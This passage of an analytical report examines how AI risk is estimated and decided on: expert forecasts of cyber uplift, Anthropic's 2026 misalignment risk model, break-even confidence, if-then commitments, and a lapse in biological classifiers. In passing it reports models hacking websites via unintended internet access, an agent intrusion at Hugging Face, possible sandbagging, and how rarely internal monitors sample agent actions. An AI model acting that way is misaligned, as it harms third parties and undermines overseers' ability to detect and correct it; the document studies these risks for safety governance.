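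Of 20 experts invited, 11 accepted, nine attended and seven stayed to the end of the two-hour workshop. Murray and colleagues then discarded the answers of two people who had misunderstood the question, which left five estimates for the hardest task. Three people in one group put the criminals' chance of success at 70%, 70% and 75%, while both people in the other group put it at 38%.

The first group thought many criminals lack technical skill, so a model that could solve hard puzzles would help them a lot. The second thought real attacks are messier than puzzles, and that few criminals know how to get the best out of a model. Both groups had seen the same material, so the difference presumably came from who was in each group and what they said to one another. One member of the second group wrote that the discussion had shifted their attention from whether the puzzle was hard to whether it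 resembled a real network. The close agreement within each group is therefore weak evidence that its members were right.

Across both groups, the experts thought the best models of early 2025 would raise the criminals' chance from 25% to between 30% and 35%, and that a model able to solve all of Cybench would raise it to between 40% and 65%. Some participants said they felt inclined to give a higher number each time because the tasks came in order of difficulty.

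The disagreement over the hardest task would nearly double or halve the total for the whole attack. If the experts disagreed by as much about three other steps, their totals would differ by a factor of about 13. Murray and colleagues concluded that more puzzles of this kind would not help, since the experts disagreed about what a good score meant. They recommended tests closer to real attacks, including trials of how much AI helps people. The Active Site trial later showed the same need in biology.

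### Anthropic's risk model for misalignment

Anthropic applied the same logic to its own models in its August 2026 risk report, but used words instead of numbers. It wanted to estimate the harm that misaligned AI might do in eight ways, such as by sabotaging safety research or poisoning the training data of later models. The report covers Claude Mythos 5 and a slightly more capable internal system called Model 2, which Anthropic had no plans to release.

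Anthropic divides misalignment into a kind it already knows about and two kinds it might have missed. Pervasive misalignment would affect a model's behaviour across a wide range of situations, so tests should have a good chance of finding it. Context-dependent misalignment would appear only in narrower circumstances. For each kind, the risk has three factors:

Risk = chance that it exists × expected harm if it does × share of the harm that safeguards fail to prevent

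The total for the eight routes is the sum of the three products. The table arranges Anthropic's claims about the routes by factor.

| Kind of misalignment | Chance that it exists | Expected harm | Will safeguards prevent the harm? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known | Likely, by definition | Low | Likely |
| Unknown, severe and pervasive | Very unlikely | No separate rating | Somewhat likely |
| Unknown, severe and context-dependent | Included in the next column | Low | Likely |

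Two further claims cover the risks that the sum leaves out, namely that Anthropic has thought of enough routes to harm and that the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment is low.

All these ratings are judgements, although measurements inform some of them. Anthropic can test how often its monitors catch bad behaviour, and it has deliberately trained models to be misaligned to see what that looks like. But it can't measure how likely its tests are to have missed something, or how much damage would follow. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, accepts the formula as true by definition but doubts that anyone could measure what goes into it. Jurkovic and colleagues, who reviewed this part of the report for METR, had only Anthropic's own account of it and could not supply the missing measurements either.

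In April, Anthropic called the overall risk very low, though higher than for its previous models. In August it raised the rating to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents, according to Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026). Yet its claims about the eight routes still implied a very low risk. Anthropic chose "low" because it had become less certain of the analysis, as thezvi explains.

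This adjustment was sensible, and an adjustment like it can easily be larger than the original estimate. Suppose the factors give a risk of 0.1%, but there is a 5% chance that the analysis is badly wrong and the risk is really 10%. The overall risk is then 0.95 × 0.1% + 0.05 × 10%, or about 0.6%. The overall rating could hardly have stayed at "very low" anyway, because Anthropic rated one part of the total, the risk from deliberately engineered misalignment, as low.

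### Steps that fail together

Much of Anthropic's case depends on its first claim, that its models are unlikely to be good at secretly evading oversight. If this is true, finding no severe misalignment is good evidence that there is none, and Anthropic's monitors would probably catch a model that misbehaved. Both arguments fail if the claim is false. Anthropic acknowledges this, and the report's listed limitations include the possibility that its models have stronger covert abilities than it believes.

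Some invented figures show how much a shared assumption can matter. Suppose the first claim is 90% likely to be true. If it is true, the chance of unknown pervasive misalignment is 1%, and 20% of the harm would get past the safeguards. If it is false, those figures are 30% and 90%. Averaged over both cases, the chance of misalignment is 3.9% and the share of harm getting through is 27%. Multiplying the averages gives 1.1%. The correct calculation keeps the cases apart:

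0.9 × 1% × 20% + 0.1 × 30% × 90% = 2.9%

The first answer is too low because the 27% estimate is not conditional on pervasive misalignment existing and Anthropic having failed to notice it. On these figures, assuming both raises the chance that the first claim is false from 10% to 77%, and the share of harm getting through rises to 74%. Multiplying 3.9% by 74% gives the correct answer, 2.9%.

The blogger thezvi makes a similar objection to Anthropic's claim that safeguards are somewhat likely to prevent harm from unknown pervasive misalignment. People are unlikely to have dealt with a problem they haven't detected. Anthropic's "somewhat" partly allows for this, but thezvi points out that Anthropic had recently missed problems in one of its own evaluations, in which models had unintended access to the internet 141,006 times and hacked real websites in three incidents. Anthropic found out only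 when events at OpenAI prompted it to review its records.

SaferAI's cyber models have a similar weakness, because they all assume that benchmark scores are accurate. If a model underperforms on purpose, or evaluators don't try hard enough to bring out its abilities, every scenario will understate the risk. SaferAI expects that a number representing this possibility would matter more than any other in the model.

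SaferAI also treats the number of attackers as unrelated to their chance of success, although easier attacks should lead more people to try. It replies that its estimates do assume the success of earlier steps and a given benchmark result, and that modelling every other connection would take too much computing. It could include a shared cause, such as the attackers' skill, in a Bayesian network, a diagram of which events affect which others. This would be more accurate but need many more estimates, and as Jackson and colleagues note, experts already find it hard to give reliable ones.

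### Paths that nobody listed

Leaving out a necessary step makes the risk estimate too high, while leaving out a whole path to harm always makes it too low. Analysts can allow for missing paths by adding a "leak", an extra probability that the harm happens in some way they haven't described. SaferAI set its leak to zero for simplicity, though it accepted that it had not found every path. Carlsmith wrote that the true risk should be somewhat higher than the product of the six steps' probabilities, because some disasters would not follow those steps.

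SaferAI also concedes that its modelling favours attacks that resemble past ones. It might miss, for example, an AI agent that attacks self-driving cars with a new kind of computer worm. SaferAI replies that its models cover only the next 12 months, and that completely new attacks are probably a small part of the risk over such a short period. That is plausible for ordinary cybercrime but much less convincing for loss of control, which has no past cases.

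Anthropic says it looked carefully for other routes and thinks its eight are enough. thezvi disagrees, partly because a developer that has prepared for eight problems can't assume it is equally ready for a ninth. The incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face's systems seems to support this objection. According to thezvi, most of the damage was a side effect of what the models were doing, whereas Anthropic's analysis concentrates on models that cause harm deliberately.

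SaferAI's risk estimate is best read as covering only the listed scenarios, since SaferAI doesn't claim that they add up to the total risk from AI. SaferAI found that experts could give credible estimates only for very detailed scenarios, which left less time to cover more of them. If the risk from the listed scenarios alone exceeds a limit, AI is too dangerous, but a low estimate doesn't establish that AI is safe.

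### How precise can the total be?

An estimate such as $90 million a year looks like an accounting figure, even if it is based mostly on a few people's guesses about hacking puzzles. Publishing a range helps, but readers and journalists tend to remember the middle number.

SaferAI's best reply is that numerical forecasts can be shown to be wrong. A forecast of a tenfold increase in damage would look bad if losses hardly changed the next year, whereas a forecast that AI will "significantly" increase cybercrime is hard to refute. In one of its models, SaferAI predicts that once AI models have mastered the BountyBench benchmark, some gangs will carry out many more attacks that both steal and lock up a victim's files. It expects the increase to be large enough for security companies to notice.

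Such a test may be hard to interpret, because AI models and criminals' habits are changing at the same time, and an increase in attacks could have other causes. SaferAI would also like to predict the results of trials that measure how much AI helps attackers, and to publish those predictions before the results are known. This test would be easier to interpret, like the one biosecurity forecasters faced with Active Site's trial.

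Some risk analysts use broad bands instead, each covering perhaps a tenfold range. Bands suit the quality of the evidence better, although a small difference can still move an estimate from one band to the next. Anthropic's verbal ratings avoid false precision altogether, but they are difficult to combine. If an event is "very unlikely" and safeguards are "somewhat likely" to prevent the harm, one reader could multiply the probabilities and get 0.1% while another gets 2%, and neither could show from the words alone that the other was wrong.

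## How should a decision-maker use a judgement that rests on assumptions?

A decision-maker can often cope with an imprecise risk estimate, because the decision usually depends on whether the risk exceeds some limit. Likewise, a company deciding whether to release a model, or a regulator deciding whether to allow it, needs to know only whether an assumption is likely enough to be true, not exactly how likely it is.

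### How sure is sure enough?

Let a be the risk if the assumption holds, b the risk if it fails, and L the highest risk the decision-maker will accept. It follows from the law of total probability that the overall risk stays within the limit as long as confidence in the assumption is at least:

break-even confidence = (b − L) / (b − a)

If the risk is 1% when the assumption holds and 20% when it fails, and the limit is 2%, the decision-maker needs to be at least 18/19, or about 95%, confident that the assumption holds. If the risk is above the limit even when the assumption holds, no amount of confidence is enough. If it is below the limit even when the assumption fails, the decision-maker can ignore the assumption. In the table, the risk when the assumption holds stays at 1% and the other two numbers vary.

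| Risk if the assumption fails | Confidence needed for a 2% limit | Confidence needed for a 5% limit |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75% | None |
| 20% | 95% | 79% |
| 50% | 98% | 92% |
| 100% | 99% | 96% |

The bottom row is useful when an evaluator can't say what would happen if the assumption failed. The decision-maker can suppose that failure would certainly lead to disaster and check whether the assumption is still believable enough to rely on.

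Most verdicts depend on several assumptions, which makes the standard harder to meet. METR's report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max listed five. If the failure of any one of them would raise the risk to 20%, meeting a 2% limit requires 95% confidence that all five are true. If they are independent, each has to be about 99% likely.

### What a check is worth

Suppose that releasing a model would bring a benefit of 5, the harm would be a loss of 100, and holding the model back has a value of 0. With the same risks of harm, 1% if the assumption holds and 20% if it fails, release has an expected value of 5 − 1 = 4 in the first case and 5 − 20 = −15 in the second.

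A decision-maker with 70% confidence in the assumption should expect 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 15 = −1.7 from release, so it is better to hold the model back. If someone could first find out for certain whether the assumption was true, the decision-maker could release the model if it was and hold it back otherwise, for an expected gain of 0.7 × 4 = 2.8. The check is therefore worth up to 2.8, minus any loss from the delay.

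| Confidence in the assumption | Best choice without a check | Value of a perfect check |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | Hold back | 1.2 |
| 70% | Hold back | 2.8 |
| 79% | Either | 3.2 |
| 90% | Release | 1.5 |
| 99% | Release | 0.15 |

Checking an assumption is most useful near the break-even point, where the decision could easily go either way. An evaluator with time to check only one or two assumptions should choose those near that point, even if others seem more doubtful.

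Real checks make mistakes. Suppose a check confirms a true assumption 95% of the time but also confirms a false one 20% of the time. If the decision-maker releases the model only after a pass, the expected value is 0.7 × 0.95 × 4 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 15, or about 1.8. If the check confirms a false assumption 60% of the time, it is worth nothing, because a pass would raise the decision-maker's confidence from 70% to 78.7%, just short of the 78.9% needed for release. The model would stay unreleased whatever the result. Asking a company whether it is sure may be a check of this kind, since people who are honestly mistaken will say yes.

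These calculations treat a 1% chance of losing 100 as equal to a certain loss of 1. Many people would want to be more cautious about a catastrophe. They can do this by counting it as a larger loss or by setting a fixed limit on the risk.

A larger problem is that the decision-maker may not bear all of the loss. If a company would suffer only 20 of the 100, release is worth 5 − 4 = 1 to the company even when the assumption is false. The company would then release the model either way, so a check worth 2.8 to society would be worth nothing to the company. This is a good reason for someone else to require the check.

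### What the EU Code asks for

The EU's Code of Practice is the most detailed attempt to do this so far, although signing it is voluntary. Signatories promise to test their most capable models rigorously enough that others could reproduce the results. They must try as hard as a realistic attacker would to bring out a model's abilities, and they must reduce the chance that the model deceives them by underperforming. These requirements address two of the assumptions that Barnett and Thiergart wanted developers to justify.

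Signatories must also have qualified, independent outside evaluators test the model, and give them enough access, information and time. Signatories may not store or analyse the evaluators' inputs or the model's outputs without permission. A signatory can do without outside evaluators if the model is at least about as safe as one that has already been through the full process, or if it searched early and properly and could not find anyone suitable. In the second case, it has to count the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.

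That last rule is sensible because it makes an unchecked assumption a reason for caution. But the Code doesn't specify how much caution, and the company decides that for itself. A company that was already confident could acknowledge the extra uncertainty and release the model anyway.

### When nobody will give a number

Evaluators are often unwilling to say how likely a developer's claim is to be true. Without that estimate, the overall risk in the example could be anywhere from 1%, if the assumption is true, to 20%, if it is false. A decision-maker whose maximum acceptable risk is below 1% or above 20% can decide from this range alone. Others can narrow it with even a vague opinion, since anyone who thinks the assumption is more likely true than not should put the risk below 10.5%.

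It is also easier to judge whether a probability is above or below the break-even point than to estimate the probability itself. An engineer who would refuse to put a probability on a statement about training may still be able to say whether such statements turn out wrong more than one time in 20. Since one of Anthropic's answers changed under METR's questioning, it is hard to be 95% confident in answers that nobody has questioned.

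Acting on the worst case is too strict as a general rule, since it would block any model whose verdict depends on an assumption that nobody could verify. It makes more sense when the harm would be permanent and the benefit could wait.

A decision-maker can also look for a reversible option. Suppose the company in the example could first run a trial at a tenth of the scale, with a tenth of the benefit and harm. At 70% confidence, the trial alone has an expected value of −0.17. But if it would expose a false assumption four times out of five, and never raise a false alarm, being able to release the model fully afterwards adds 0.7 × 4 − 0.3 × 0.2 × 15 = 1.9. The whole plan is worth about 1.7, which is better than releasing the model at once or holding it back.

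Anthropic has done something like this. It first used its internal Model 2 in parts of the company with better controls, according to thezvi. It gave Claude Mythos 5 only to invited organisations and gave the public a version with broader safeguards, according to rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026).

Some releases only look reversible. A company can't recall a model's weights once they are public, so it has to be right the first time. Access through a website is easier to withdraw, but rivals can still train their own models on the answers they have already collected. rud.is reports that Anthropic's definition of a successful attempt at this starts at roughly 10,000 transcripts. A few customers could collect that many quite quickly. A trial also can't expose a model that behaves well only while the stakes are low.

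### "Given safeguards" and "if we adopt safeguards"

Sometimes the decision-maker can make an assumption true. If the risk is judged to be low provided a company screens its users, a regulator can make screening a condition of release. But the regulator then needs to know what effect the safeguard would have, and a figure for "the risk given that safeguards are adopted" may not measure that effect.

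Suppose one model in five is dangerous. A dangerous model has a 20% chance of causing harm without a safeguard and a 5% chance with it. Any other model has a 1% chance without it and a 0.5% chance with it. The safeguard lowers the risk for both kinds of model. But companies adopt it mostly after seeing something alarming, so 90% of dangerous models have it and only 10% of the others do.

| | With the safeguard | Without it |
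|---|---|---|
| Risk among models whose developers chose this | 3.6% | 1.5% |
| Risk if every developer had to do this | 1.4% | 4.8% |

The first row gives the evidential reading, which is what someone should believe on learning that a model has the safeguard. Models with the safeguard are more than twice as risky as those without it, because most of the models that have it are the dangerous ones. The second row gives the causal reading, which is what would happen if someone added the safeguard to all models or removed it from all. Statisticians write the first as P(H|S) and the second as P(H|do(S)), where S is the safeguard.

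A regulator who confused the two could conclude from the first row that the safeguard was dangerous and ban it, which would raise the average risk in this example to 4.8%.

The Forecasting Research Institute's biosecurity study avoided the problem by specifying in the question how many non-experts could make influenza. Its experts therefore could not treat the safeguards as a sign that AI had become more dangerous.

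The confusion is especially likely in AI safety because many developers have promised to add safeguards when their models become more dangerous. If they keep those promises, the models with the strongest safeguards will tend to be the most dangerous.

### Decisions made in advance

These promises are called if-then commitments. Painter (2025), who was METR's policy director, explains in *Challenges in Creating “If-Then Commitments” for Extreme Security* how METR meant them to work. A company names the abilities it could not yet handle safely, tests its models for them, and decides beforehand what protection each would require. If a model could guide a novice through making a biological weapon, for example, the company would need strong evidence that the model refused such requests and that nobody could steal its weights. If the protection wasn't ready, the company would stop developing more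 capable models until it was.

An if-then commitment turns a conditional judgement into a decision. The company works out what it should do if a capability appears, while it has no finished product waiting and no immediate pressure to beat a rival. The commitment also lets people who disagree about the future agree on a plan. Someone who thinks dangerous AI is decades away can accept it, since they expect it to require nothing of the company for a long time.

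Painter says the policies also led companies to hire more people for security and safety, because that work might one day delay a new model. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, by one of the people who developed the idea with METR in 2023, likewise lists this pressure as the first goal of such policies. By early 2025, up to 20 companies had agreed at a summit in Seoul to write them.

The original proposal had an escape clause that let a company carry on if it thought the risk from AI was already intolerable and that stopping would make things worse. The company would then have to tell the authorities, call for the state to intervene, and be open with its staff and the public about the danger. When Painter described the clause, an audience member pointed out that it seemed to let a company defect as soon as somebody else did.

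Earlier versions of Anthropic's policy committed it not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever its competitors did. The February 2026 version separates what Anthropic plans to do itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic says it cannot promise to follow the industry recommendations on its own. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July update, keeps this approach. Anthropic argues that if one careful developer paused while others went ahead, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the careful one could no longer do useful safety research at the frontier. It says this situation has not arisen yet but is likely enough to prepare for.

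Anthropic's remaining commitment to pause depends on what it knows about its competitors. "Highly capable" here means past the company's threshold for automating AI research.

| What Anthropic would have to know | What it promises |
|---|---|
| It has or will soon have a highly capable model, and there is clear evidence that no competitor soon will | To delay until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
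| There is strong evidence that all competitors with such models, or about to have them, can make strong safety arguments | To delay until its own precautions are at least as good as theirs |
| There is strong evidence that a competitor has a much better safeguard, which Anthropic could copy at no greater cost | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |

Neither promise to delay applies when a careless competitor is close behind, which is probably the most likely case and the one the change was meant to address. Anthropic also admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether a scenario applies. An evaluator already struggles to find out what one cooperative company has done in training, and Anthropic would need strong evidence about several uncooperative ones.

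The argument for the change is partly reasonable. An unconditional pause by one company might well achieve little, and a promise to match others could encourage them to improve. But the argument also suits a company that wants to keep going, and the company decides for itself whether its conditions have been met. The new policy keeps some duties from the old escape clause. If Anthropic thinks the industry's risk is high and justifies going ahead largely by pointing to its competitors, it must say what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. In that case, its board and the trust that helps oversee the company must also both approve the risk report.

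Anthropic has also changed the "if" part of its commitment. Its threshold for new biological and chemical weapons used to cover AI that could "significantly help" the relevant attackers, but since May 2026 it has covered AI that can "functionally substitute" for scarce experts. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the August risk report says that Anthropic's models may give such attackers significant help but do not meet the new threshold. They might have met the old one. The new wording may well describe the danger better, as Anthropic says it does, but a commitment is worth much less if the company can redefine its condition just as a model comes close to meeting it.

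Anthropic has also revised its threshold for automated research twice since February. In July it added that the threshold would not be met if AI tools were making research dramatically faster but overall progress was steady or slowing. METR's November finding that Anthropic had plausibly crossed its early warning threshold therefore concerned the threshold as the company had revised it in July.

thezvi no longer takes thresholds like these literally. He expects a leading company to change the threshold, or find some other way round it, if a model crosses it but seems harmless. But he also expects such a company to act if a model is obviously dangerous without technically crossing the line, and thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have made mostly good decisions about what to release. Mythos 5 supports the second point. Anthropic's policy has no threshold for hacking, rud.is notes, yet the company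 kept the model from general release until it had stronger safeguards. And in April Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks a pause appropriate.

If a company is free to choose whether to pause, outsiders can't plan around its good judgement as they could around a binding promise. The obvious remedy is for somebody else to decide whether the condition has been met. Anthropic agrees in principle, and writes in its policy that outside bodies covering all the leading developers should probably decide whose safety arguments are good enough.

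### When an assumption fails after the decision

A judgement about Anthropic's biological safeguards rested on an assumption that was false all along. The company uses classifiers, separate AI models that read conversations and block those that might help someone make a biological weapon. It first released models with these safeguards in May 2025. In its August 2026 risk report, the company disclosed that until April 2026 the classifiers had not run on any traffic from the platforms where contractors chat with its models and rate the answers.

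About 50,000 people had used those platforms, in some 133 million exchanges. Outside firms had vetted the users, but many of those firms could not have screened out even a fairly unsophisticated attacker, The Next Web reports from Anthropic's account. The safeguards failed because a setting intended only for internal use turned off both blocking and logging, so nothing reached the people who would normally have reviewed suspicious conversations. A safeguard that fails this way looks the same to its operators as one that has nothing to catch.

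Anthropic then had another model, Claude Sonnet 5, search everything the contractors had typed. It flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, Anthropic's own teams had produced 757, and another 378 were deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read the remaining 62 and a random 30 from the safety tests. They found a handful of conversations that might have had both harmless and harmful uses, but no clearly concerning misuse.

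This is fairly good evidence that nothing terrible happened, but it has one weak point. Anthropic acknowledges in a footnote that an attacker could probably have got a job with one of its contractors, and that a role testing the safeguards would have been enough. Such a person's questions would be among the 378 transcripts from safety tests, and staff read only 30 of those. If just one of the 378 was malicious, a random sample of 30 would miss it 92% of the time.

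Anthropic published its February risk report while the gap was still open. The report "did not consider our human feedback platforms as a risk surface", so Anthropic never wrote down the assumption that the classifiers covered all relevant traffic. It rated the biological and chemical risk "very low" in that report, but now says the risk in February was low. Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* gives the new wording as low but not negligible.

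Anthropic was right to change the rating even though it found no misuse. The February verdict was about the likelihood of harm, and a gap this size raised that likelihood whether or not anyone used it. Anthropic also concluded that there was an "increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us". The same report contains one such issue, which thezvi describes. Filters meant to keep certain research transcripts out of the training data had been set up wrongly, and nobody noticed for several generations of models.

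Anthropic closed the gap in April but did not revise the February rating until August, so the correction was slow to reach anyone who had relied on that rating. Under Anthropic's current policy, a much more capable new model can trigger an extra report between the regular ones, but a failed safeguard does not. Anthropic must report noteworthy changes in its safeguards, but generally does so in the next regular report, which can be up to six months away. The EU Code is stricter, since signatories must update their report to the AI Office when they have reason to believe that the case for a model's safety has been seriously undermined.

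### What to write down

The classifier gap suggests that a conditional judgement others will rely on should state its assumptions precisely enough for someone to notice an exception. Throughout the eleven months, it was true that "we use biological classifiers" but false that "classifiers run on all traffic, including contractors'". Writing down the second assumption might have led somebody to check it.

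Anthropic can truthfully say that it monitors how its staff use AI agents, but a reader who takes this to mean that every action is read will be far too confident. One of its monitors reads 25% of the potentially serious actions by common coding agents and only 0.2% of most other internal traffic in which a model uses tools. At 0.2%, an agent would have to take about 350 suspicious actions before that monitor had an even chance of reading one of them.

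The record should also name who vouches for the assumption and how they know. A senior manager can sign a statement about the classifiers, but the engineer who runs the contractor platform is more likely to know about an odd setting. The check also has to suit the way the assumption could fail. Counting alarms would not have revealed the gap, because there may be no alarms either when nothing is wrong or when a classifier is not working. Sending a harmless test message that should trigger the classifier along every route, and confirming that it appeared in the log each time, would probably have revealed the gap within a day.

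Finally, the record should state what would reopen the verdict and who must then be told. The table applies this to three assumptions from earlier cases. The entries are suggestions, not anyone's current practice.

| Assumption | Who vouches for it | How they check it | What reopens the verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological classifiers run on all traffic, including contractors' | The engineer responsible for each route | Regular test messages on every route | A test message gets through, or someone opens a new route |
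| Training put almost no pressure on the model's chain of thought | The staff who ran the training | Inspecting the scoring code and a sample of training episodes | The share of affected episodes exceeds a stated figure |
| The developer will have no breakthrough in the next six months | Nobody can, but the head of research can promise to report one | Testing each new internal model against the forecast | An internal model exceeds the forecast's upper limit |

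The second row needs a figure because "almost no pressure" has been wrong more than once. Anthropic estimates that scoring during training exposed the chain of thought in at least 5.1% of the episodes used to train Claude Mythos Preview and at least 2.7% of those used to train Mythos 5. The company had believed that it had removed almost all such leaks, then found more.

A company with hundreds of assumptions can't watch them all equally closely, but it can use the break-even calculation to decide which need the most attention. An assumption that could fail without pushing the risk over the limit needs only a line in the record, while one that has to be 99% certain should be tested continuously.

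### The evidence METR wants developers to share

In its proposal on loss-of-control risks, METR wants developers to replace some of these assumptions with evidence that they produce with METR's help and make public.

Studying internal incidents would help show whether a model with a clean record is well behaved or has just learned to avoid getting caught. Testing whether agents could do serious harm unnoticed would check the assumption that monitoring works. METR's forecast for OpenAI assumed that no breakthrough was coming, and regular figures on how much AI is speeding up a company's research would show much sooner if that assumption was no longer safe.

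The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* describes a separate METR proposal from July. METR wants companies to log incidents systematically and investigate the worst ones in depth, with independent researchers leading or at least reviewing the work. The investigators would try to establish what the agent did, whether it deceived people or worked with other copies of itself, and whether it would have gone further in other circumstances. They would then look for the cause in how the company trained and used the model. To do this, they would need to study the model's training data and run it themselves, which METR and Redwood Research could not do at OpenAI.

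METR's plan would still leave the developer in control of much of the evidence. The company would have to agree to take part, and some findings would probably be too sensitive to publish, as most of the best evidence in METR's autumn investigation at Anthropic was. The evaluator's independence also matters. Anthropic's first evaluator with employee-like access under its new scheme is the consulting firm Accenture, which Anthropic will pay directly and with which it already runs a joint business group, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. A group of evaluators has argued in an open letter that nobody in this role should have other significant business with the company they examine. A decision-maker who has to be 95% sure of an assumption should want to know whether the person vouching for it has a financial reason not to say it is false.
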